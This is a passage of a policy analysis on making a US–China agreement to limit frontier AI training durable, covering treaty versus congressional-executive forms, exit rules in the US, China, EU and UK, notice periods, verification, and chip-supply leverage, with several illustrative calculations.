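The Senate's new composition favours a congressional-executive agreement over a treaty. If every Democrat voted in favour, a congressional-executive agreement would need 4 Republican senators to reach the usual 60 votes, while a treaty would need 11 to reach 67. The congressional-executive form also has the advantage Hathaway saw in it, since one statute could approve the agreement, bar unilateral exit and set limits for companies.

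The advantage disappears if the president objects to the bar. Overriding a veto is harder than approving a treaty, because it takes two thirds of the House as well as of the Senate.

Congress could also save time by agreeing in advance on the procedure for its vote. Under the fast-track procedure it has used for trade deals, Congress first set negotiating objectives and then had to vote on the finished deal within 90 session days, without amendments. An AI version could specify the minimum inspections and the bar on exit that any agreement must contain. Negotiators could then tell partners what Congress was likely to accept. Fast-track rules also prevent a filibuster, so a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

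### The mirror principle and its critics

Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, has argued that a president cannot withdraw from some agreements unilaterally, even if Congress has not prohibited it. Under his mirror principle, leaving an agreement should require about as much participation by Congress as the law required for joining it. A president could end a sole executive agreement alone. But if Congress had a substantial part in approving an AI agreement, the president could not exclude Congress from the decision to leave.

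Under a strict version of the principle, leaving a treaty would take 67 senators because joining did, so 34 could keep the country in a treaty that most of Congress wanted to end. The NATO law avoids this by letting the president withdraw with either two-thirds of the Senate or an ordinary act of Congress, and an AI agreement could copy this rule.

Defenders of presidential power reply that the Constitution often treats starting something differently from ending it. For example, the Senate must confirm a cabinet secretary, but the president can dismiss one alone. The Justice Department makes the broader claim that only the president may decide on withdrawal, based on the president's power over diplomacy. If that claim is right, neither an explicit bar nor the mirror principle would stop a president from withdrawing alone.

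A court would probably begin with Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Jackson wrote that a president who acts against the will of Congress has power at its "lowest ebb" and can prevail only if Congress has no power over the matter. Silence from Congress helps a president who wants to leave an agreement, so an explicit bar on withdrawal is much safer than relying on Koh's principle.

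An AI agreement may be easier to defend in court than the NATO law. Training commercial models, selling chips and running data centres are all commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. The president's claim would be stronger for limits on military AI, because the president is commander in chief. Congress could put the commercial and military limits under separate clauses, so that a court could strike down one without ending the other.

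The Senate could try to prevent a president from unilaterally terminating a treaty by attaching a condition when it consents to the treaty. The American Law Institute's 1987 *Restatement* of foreign relations law, an influential summary by legal scholars, says such a condition would presumably bind a president who then ratified the treaty. No court has confirmed this, and a later president could argue that he never accepted the condition.

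Congress should write any bar on exit from an AI agreement in terms that leave little to interpret, as the US withdrawal from the World Health Organization shows. When Congress authorised American membership by joint resolution in 1948, it allowed the country to leave on one year's notice and required it to pay what it owed for the current financial year. Trump ordered withdrawal in January 2025, and the United States left a year later with about $260 million in unpaid dues. The administration followed the notice rule, which was clear, but a State Department official disputed that the law, which was less clear about payment, made it a condition of leaving.

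Negotiators could also write the domestic check into the agreement. Swaine suggested that treaties could require a departing state to disclose its authority to withdraw under its own law. An AI agreement could go further by requiring proof of the legislature's approval for a withdrawal notice to be valid. Other governments could then treat a notice without Congress's approval as having no effect, whatever American courts decided. A president could still ignore the agreement, but that would be a breach rather than a lawful exit.

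### How much warning a partner needs

The best argument for making exit difficult is that a partner may give up a position in AI that it cannot easily recover. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China stopped training large models under an agreement and the United States later left, China would restart from behind. The United States would also take a risk, and Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement gives up the American lead.

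A long notice period can reduce this risk without any legislative veto. How long it needs to be depends on how quickly each side could resume training:

months of exposure = partner's restart time − (notice period + departing state's restart time)

If the result is negative, the exposure is zero. The formula assumes that partners may start rebuilding as soon as they receive notice, which the agreement would have to allow.

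How quickly a country could restart depends on what it has kept. If both countries keep their chips in monitored data centres, they might be able to restart within a month. A country that has dismantled its data centres needs longer. Finke cites 4 months as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far and 12 months as the fastest planned time for one that uses a gigawatt of power. If a country has given up both its chips and the industry that makes them, Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more.

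| Situation when the United States gives notice | Partner's restart time | American restart time | Exposure with 4 months' notice | Exposure with 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries have kept their chips | 1 month | 1 month | None | None |
| Only the partner has dismantled its data centres | 12 months | 1 month | 7 months | None |
| Only the partner has given up its chip industry | 120 months | 1 month | 115 months | 107 months |
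| Both countries have given up their chip industries | 120 months | 120 months | None | None |

These figures, which leave out any lead that existed before the agreement, suggest that the main risk to partners is giving up more than the United States does. If both sides keep their chips under seal, or both dismantle them, neither is left at much of a disadvantage, even if the notice period is short. But no realistic notice period protects a partner that gives up its chip industry while the United States keeps its own.

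The MIRI draft deals with this by requiring a departing state to disable its chips before it leaves, so that it would take longer to restart. But a president determined to leave the agreement to build more powerful AI has little reason to destroy the chips first. The threat of sanctions or strikes might make a small country comply, but it is less credible against the United States. Scher and colleagues mention several alternatives that would need less cooperation at the time of exit. For example, each country could fit its chips with switches that let the other permanently shut them down.

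Finke recommends four months because he worries about a different danger, that a state outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up. The members would then need to resume training before it finished its data centre, and a 12-month notice period could leave them bound by the limit while it overtook them. If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, he would not include a withdrawal clause. A treaty could address both concerns by requiring 12 months' notice in general but letting the parties jointly raise the limit sooner if an outsider started catching up.

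Advance notice of withdrawal protects a partner's relative position but not the agreement's safety benefits. If China signed mainly because it feared an American lead, a year's warning might be almost as good as a legislative veto. If it signed because it believed that anyone's superintelligence could kill everyone, which is the premise of the MIRI draft's preamble, extra time to resume training would help little, and a veto that kept the United States in the agreement would be worth much more.

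### Secret breach

A state that wants to train a prohibited model may have no reason to announce that it is leaving the agreement. It could stay in and train the model secretly while its partners continued to observe the limits, and a veto over exit would not prevent this.

To compare the value of a veto with that of better verification, suppose that the United States has a 10 percent chance each year of lawfully leaving an agreement and a 10 percent chance of secretly breaking it. The chance that it does neither for five years is (0.9 × 0.9)⁵, or about 35 percent.

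| Safeguard | Lawful exit, per year | Secret breach, per year | Chance of neither in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 35% |
| Legislature blocks half of exits | 5% | 10% | 46% |
| Verification deters half of breaches | 10% | 5% | 46% |
| Legislature blocks half of exits, but half of those become secret breaches | 5% | 12.5% | 40% |

If open exit and secret breach are equally great risks, a veto on exit and better verification help equally. But a veto may cause some of the breaches it is supposed to make unnecessary. Finke similarly warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little control over their own decisions. A secret breach also harms a partner more than an open exit does, because the partner does not know to respond. Negotiators who can obtain only one safeguard should therefore usually choose verification.

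The United States would find it harder than some other countries to hide a breach. Private companies build its frontier models, and many employees, competitors and journalists watch those companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the world's top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and their draft agreement would offer protection and asylum to anyone who reported a violation. The larger risk may be that the United States openly leaves the agreement or openly refuses to comply, which makes the domestic rule on exit more important. A secret military project, however, would be harder to detect than a breach by a private company.

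Verification can also depend on the same president. Under the MIRI draft, a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council. A president who could not leave the agreement could therefore still block inspections of American sites, and China could block inspections of Chinese ones. The draft reduces this problem by letting each country use its own satellites and intelligence services and by giving it all the information the coalition collects. Still, partners should not accept verification as a substitute for a veto over exit unless the inspected country cannot refuse an inspection.

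Verification and long notice periods can replace much of what a legislative veto offers if both sides keep similar capacities and can detect training within weeks. A veto is more valuable if one side must make larger or less reversible sacrifices, or if partners mainly want the limits themselves to last.

### An executive agreement first, a statute later

Even a good bar on exit may take too long to approve. The Senate approved New START nearly nine months after the presidents signed it, which is longer than the seven-month American lead that Finke assumes. Legislation could take even longer. Meanwhile, more countries would acquire AI chips, and Scher and colleagues warn that this would make the chips harder to track.

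The United States could begin with measures that a president can carry out alone and ask Congress for a statute later. The appendix to the MIRI draft describes a staged route, though it does not specify which American legal form each stage would take. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration. They would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential information about powerful systems each year, and warn each other before large training runs. They would adopt the full agreement only after testing ways to verify limits on training. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to a second-stage channel but had not issued the kind of declaration on responsible AI that the first stage calls for.

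Earlier agreements that started this way had very different results. In 1947 the United States joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) through a protocol that applied it "provisionally" and let members leave on 60 days' notice. The Truman administration hoped Congress would approve a larger trade organisation but gave up in 1950. The provisional agreement nevertheless lasted until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Congress had already authorised the president to cut tariffs, and each round of cuts gave exporters a reason to defend the agreement.

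The 2015 Iran nuclear deal also left legislation until later. For the first eight years, American presidents would suspend sanctions with waivers. In October 2023 the administration was to ask Congress to end many of those sanctions permanently, and Iran's government was to ask its parliament to ratify stronger inspections. Trump left the deal in 2018. Iran had to shrink its nuclear programme at the start, but its main benefit, sanctions relief, was not due to be secured in law until after two American presidential elections.

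The three-term example shows roughly when the staged route is worthwhile. Suppose the president signs an executive agreement at once, and Congress has an even chance of barring unilateral exit by the end of the first term. If it does, the legislature blocks half of exits in the second and third terms. An agreement that survives the first term then lasts an average of 1.57 further terms with the bar and 1.19 without it. Overall, the agreement lasts an average of 0.7 × (1 + 0.5 × 1.57 + 0.5 × 1.19), or about 1.67 terms.

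If the parties instead refuse to start without the bar, and so have no agreement if Congress rejects it, the average is only 1.09 terms. Waiting is better only if Congress is more than about 80 percent likely to approve the bar. The threshold is 70 percent in a straight choice between an entrenched agreement and an ordinary one. It is higher here because parties taking the staged route can still obtain the bar later.

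However, a partner that had to give up 2 at the start would refuse an agreement worth 1.67. The first stage should therefore ask only for steps that partners can reverse, such as sharing test results, reporting incidents and sealing chips in monitored data centres. If the United States later left, partners could break the seals. They should not dismantle chips or factories until Congress has passed the bar on exit.

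The second stage also needs a deadline before the next change of president. If the two governments signed an executive agreement in early 2027, Congress would have less than two years to pass the statute before a new president took office on 20 January 2029. If Congress missed that date, it would be safer to continue the reversible measures and postpone the irreversible ones than to let the agreement expire, because automatic expiry would let opponents end the agreement by delaying the vote. Supporters in Congress would still have a reason to act, because the partners would not make their largest concessions until the statute passed.

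## Exit decisions in China and other leading AI states

A statute that barred US presidents from withdrawing from an AI agreement on their own would help to reassure China, but Congress would first want to know what stops China from leaving. Chinese law already gives the legislature a veto over treaty exit, but the Communist Party controls the legislature.

### The formal rule in China

China's constitution lets the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decide whether to ratify or abrogate important treaties. The committee has about 170 members and makes laws between the annual sessions of the full congress. Under China's 1990 law on treaty procedure, the State Council, China's cabinet, refers a signed treaty to the committee, and the president must follow the committee's decision. Article 19 requires the same procedure for amending or leaving a treaty as for joining it. The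 law is therefore close to the mirror principle that Koh defends for the United States.

The procedure covers political treaties, treaties that conflict with Chinese law, and any agreement whose parties decide that it needs ratification. The State Council decides alone on multilateral treaties that states can join by "acceptance". The Standing Committee would therefore have to approve both joining and leaving an AI agreement that required ratification, while the State Council could probably do both alone if the agreement allowed acceptance.

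The committee regularly uses its power over treaty entry. In April 2015, for example, it approved a protocol on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Central Asia that a Chinese diplomat had signed almost a year earlier, according to the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law* (2015). In 2016 it also approved the Paris Agreement, which President Obama joined without a vote in Congress.

The procedure for exit is less developed. Bu Lu, a law professor at Soochow University, points out in *On the Unilateral Withdrawal from International Treaties* (2018) that it is unclear whether the State Council should submit the decision to leave or the notice it plans to send, and whether the committee has to publish its approval. The date of the notice determines when an exit takes effect. Bu thinks the committee should control that date, but the law doesn't say so.

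### Who decides in practice

Party leaders consider important treaties before the Standing Committee does. Since January 2023, officials have had to report any treaty involving vital national interests to the party's Central Committee before concluding it, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). An AI agreement with the United States would almost certainly qualify. If withdrawal follows the same procedure as entry, party leaders would also decide on it before the legislature voted.

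The Standing Committee openly accepts the party's authority. Its 2026 legislative plan commits it to seek instructions from the party centre on major questions in lawmaking. In his March 2026 work report, the committee's chairman, Zhao Leji, credited the year's work to the strong leadership of the Central Committee "with Comrade Xi Jinping at its core". Zhao also sits with Xi on the party's highest body, the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee. Under Tsebelis's absorption rule, a legislature this close to the leadership does not count as a separate veto player.

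Members have occasionally refused to pass a bill. In April 1999 a proposal to replace road fees with a fuel tax fell one vote short of a majority, with 77 of the committee's 154 members in favor. It passed six months later. But the leadership cares much more about a security treaty than about a fuel tax, so the episode gives little reason to expect members to resist an exit.

China also has no dedicated AI statute that could outlast an agreement. The 2026 plan lists AI among the subjects for research and drafting but gives no date for a first reading. Even if the committee passed one, the party could have it repealed, so a foreign government could not rely on it as it might on an American law that a divided Congress would refuse to repeal.

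### China's record of staying in treaties

Bu writes that China has not unilaterally withdrawn from a treaty on its own initiative since the People's Republic was founded in 1949. Even its alliance with the Soviet Union, signed in 1950, ran its full 30 years. The Standing Committee decided in April 1979 not to extend the alliance, and it lapsed a year later.

This record is less impressive than it sounds. China joined more than 300 multilateral treaties and 130 international organisations after 1978, according to Brookings (2020), so most of its memberships are fairly recent. Withdrawals are also rare everywhere, with Good Authority reporting that countries withdrew from an international organisation in only 2 percent of country-years since 1914. At that rate, a country would have about a 45 percent chance (0.98⁴⁰) of going 40 years without a withdrawal. The comparison is rough, because a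 state with many memberships has more chances to leave one.

China has also avoided having to exit some treaties by never becoming a party to them. It signed the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but had not ratified it more than 20 years later (Lewis 2020, *Why China Should Unsign the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*).

Other governments complain more about how China behaves while it remains a party:

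- In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought deadly battles on their border, although the 1950 alliance was still in force.
- In 2016 a tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea rejected most of the legal basis for China's claims in the South China Sea. China replied that the tribunal had no jurisdiction and refused to accept the ruling, but it did not leave the convention.
- In 2017 China's foreign ministry said that the 1984 Sino-British declaration on Hong Kong no longer had practical significance. Britain declared in 2021 that China was in continuing breach, which China denies.

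None of these disputes would have gone differently if China's legislature had a real veto over exit. The disputes suggest that partners in an AI agreement should worry more about China rejecting an inspector's finding or reinterpreting a limit than about China giving notice of withdrawal.

Political commitments have been less stable. After the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled or suspended eight channels of cooperation with the United States, including military and climate talks. Military talks resumed only after Xi met President Biden in November 2023. The AI dialogue the two countries agreed to in 2026 could stop just as quickly in a dispute unrelated to AI.

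China's government criticises American withdrawals, so a withdrawal of its own would be embarrassing. When the United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave 66 international bodies, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that such bodies serve the common interests of all countries, CGTN reported in *China: U.S. withdrawal from 66 international bodies is nothing new* (2026). Jiang He, in *The Treaty Withdrawal Mechanism*, similarly argues that some Western withdrawals were lawful but illegitimate. But Bu wants China to stop treating withdrawal as shameful and to use it without fear when a treaty conflicts with the country's core interests. If officials come to share that view, China's past record will be a poor guide to its future withdrawals.

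### Whether a one-party state can make a credible promise

The usual argument against trusting authoritarian promises is that nobody at home can stop the leader from breaking them. A leader who can reverse a commitment at will risks little by making it, so partners learn little from it about whether the leader will keep it.

However, many authoritarian leaders also have to worry about losing power. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that a leader's threats are credible if elites can coordinate to remove the leader for backing down, and if foreigners can see that they can. She expected single-party and military regimes to meet these conditions more often than personalist regimes, which are built around one person. In her data on military disputes, the other side resisted threats from most kinds of autocracy about as often as threats from democracies, but resisted threats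 from personalist regimes more often.

By this reasoning, Chinese promises may have become less credible as power moved to Xi. In 2018 the National People's Congress voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the presidential term limit, and Xi later took a third term as party leader. Outsiders cannot tell how easily his colleagues could still punish him, which Weeks's theory requires them to know.

Jessica Chen Weiss's *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013) argues that anti-foreign protests help China's leaders show resolve, because protests are hard to stop and can turn against the government. China allowed them in 1999 after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade. It prevented them in 2001 after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, signalling that it wanted a settlement. In later survey experiments with Allan Dafoe, Weiss found that Chinese respondents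 disapproved of inaction after an explicit threat of force but approved of vague threats even when no action followed.

These studies are about threats, and an AI agreement would be a promise of restraint. A nationalist public that would punish a leader for backing down against the United States might applaud him for leaving an agreement that limits Chinese technology. Audience costs could therefore make China's threats more believable without making its promise to stay in an agreement more believable.

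Long tenure is a better reason to trust such a promise. Xi has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012, while control of the White House has changed parties three times. A partner that believes Xi wants an agreement may expect it to last as long as he stays in power. The danger comes when a successor takes over. Leeds and colleagues found that new leaders with different supporters from their predecessors tended to abandon alliances in nondemocracies but not in democracies.

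The three-term example can show how much the timing of succession matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese promise has a 0.95 chance of surviving an American presidential term, but only a 0.6 chance if a new Chinese leader takes over during it.

| When a new leader takes over | Chance of surviving one term | Two terms | Three terms | Partner's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First term | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 1.71 |
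| Second term | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 2.06 |
| Third term | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 2.39 |

Even the worst of these results is better than the 1.53 for a promise that American presidents can revoke alone. A partner that had to give up 2 at the start would sign unless it expected an early succession. Xi turned 73 in 2026, so a change of leader within 12 years is likely, and he has not named a successor. The table also measures only whether China stays in the agreement, not whether it complies.

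### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Europe would matter to an AI agreement because it is a large market and its companies supply essential equipment for making chips. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers.

| | Who must agree to join | Who must agree to leave | Can the legislature refuse in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Standing Committee, if the treaty needs ratification | Standing Committee | Very unlikely against the party leadership |
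| European Union | Council, and Parliament for most important agreements | The same bodies, in recent practice | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Government, unless the Commons objects | Government, unless exit would remove rights created by statute | Rarely, if the government has a secure majority |

The EU's treaties require the European Parliament's consent to agreements that create institutions or cover subjects on which Parliament helps make law. The treaties have no equivalent rule for withdrawal, but the EU sought Parliament's consent when it left the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments. Parliament agreed in April 2024 by 560 votes to 43, and the Council then adopted the decision to withdraw. But the Council can suspend an agreement without Parliament's consent, so the EU could stop applying one before Parliament voted on leaving it.

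National governments in the EU keep control of defence, so an agreement that limited military AI would probably need approval from each of the 27 member states as well. This can allow a small legislature to hold up the whole agreement. Cope and colleagues recall that in 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region, held up the EU's trade agreement with Canada.

The EU also has a law that would implement part of a treaty limiting AI development. The AI Act applies to companies that sell models in Europe whether or not an international agreement exists, and changing it requires action by the Commission, Parliament and Council. It makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce risks, but it does not cap training, and it exempts military uses.

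British ministers must put most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them. Cope and colleagues note that ministers can try again if the Commons votes no. This requirement does not cover withdrawal, and the ruling that required a vote on Brexit depended on rights that Parliament had created by statute. Parliament could give an AI agreement similar protection by passing a law that implements it and forbids ministers to leave without a vote.

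### Why Congress might refuse to bind itself

Under an entrenched AI agreement, an American president who wanted to leave would need Congress's consent, while China's leader would need the consent of a committee that his own party controls. Senators could reasonably object that only the United States had limited its ability to leave.

The Senate has insisted on equal treatment before. In 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries, including China. But that vote was about obligations, and an AI agreement could impose the same limits on the United States and China even if their exit rules differed.

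Arms control offers a more encouraging precedent. The Senate approved the ABM and INF treaties by large majorities, even though the Soviet legislature did not restrain the Soviet leadership. It relied on satellites and, for the INF Treaty, inspections to verify Soviet compliance. But both treaties left the president free to withdraw, so the Senate has never had to decide whether to bar exit from an agreement with an authoritarian rival.

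Congress could reduce the asymmetry by allowing the president to suspend American obligations for 90 days after finding that China had left or seriously violated the agreement. A longer suspension would require a vote in Congress. Without the time limit, a president could use this exception to leave the agreement without Congress's approval by citing Chinese violations, as the United States cited Russian violations to justify leaving the INF and Open Skies treaties.

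Congress could also seek concessions from China in return for the extra security. In the three-term example, a legislature that blocks half of exits raises the value of the American promise to a partner from 1.53 to 2.19. American negotiators could therefore ask for concessions worth up to 0.66 and still leave China no worse off than under an ordinary agreement. More intrusive inspections would be a sensible request, because they address what China's record suggests is the greater risk.

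Refusing to commit also has drawbacks. The US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. When Russia revoked its own ratification in 2023, the speaker of its upper house said the treaty would remain a sham while the United States failed to act on its commitments, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Federation Council approves bill to withdraw ratification of Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2023). This may have been a pretext, but the United States provided it by not ratifying the treaty.

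### Safeguards that work without a legislature

Outside monitoring can expose a violation whatever the country's political system. China banned production of CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, under the Montreal Protocol. Scientists reported in 2018 that global emissions were rising again, and air measurements in South Korea and Japan were used to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions from the region had returned to about their earlier level. But the government had little reason to defend these factories, and it might respond differently if inspectors found a secret government AI project. Computing also leaves no trace in the air that other countries can measure, so an AI agreement would depend more on access to data centres. China has accepted routine inspections of chemical plants since 1997 but has never let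 foreigners inspect its nuclear weapons.

Both countries can also limit their risk by sealing their chips in steps. Suppose each has to seal 100,000 chips. If the United States seals all of them first and China does nothing, the United States is 100,000 chips behind. If they instead seal 10,000 at a time, and inspectors check each step before the next begins, neither can fall more than 10,000 chips behind. The weakness is that neither side has further steps to withhold after the last one, although either could still reopen its sealed chips.

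A long notice period delays a dictator as much as a president, and Bu shows how the delay can allow time for bargaining. North Korea announced on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. It suspended its withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect, after agreeing a joint statement with the United States. But in January 2003 North Korea ended the suspension and claimed that only one day of notice remained. An AI agreement should therefore require a country that suspends its withdrawal to give the full notice again if it later decides to leave.

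Bu also recommends that China restrict exit from peace and security treaties, either by omitting an exit clause or by making some obligations continue after withdrawal. If Chinese officials agree, negotiators may find it easier to write strong exit limits into the treaty itself, where they would apply equally to both countries. Someone would still have to enforce these limits. In the talks on the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States and Britain suggested that a multilateral committee assess the reasons for any withdrawal, but the final text left the judgement to each state.

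Third countries could help deter exit. Ordinary diplomatic penalties would not be enough, because Schmidt found only a small drop in cooperation after treaty exits. Control over the supply of advanced chips gives other countries more leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips that American companies design. If the governments that control these supplies joined the agreement, they could promise to cut off any country that left or blocked inspections.

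That threat might restrain the United States more than China, because export controls already deny China the best chipmaking machines and many of the best chips. To give China something to lose, the agreement would have to relax some of those controls for as long as China complied. It would also have to keep China from stockpiling enough equipment to leave without losing much, perhaps by supplying chips only to monitored data centres. The Dutch government and Taiwan would have reasons not to punish the United States, because both rely on it for protection, so a partner could not assume that they would apply the penalty equally to both countries.
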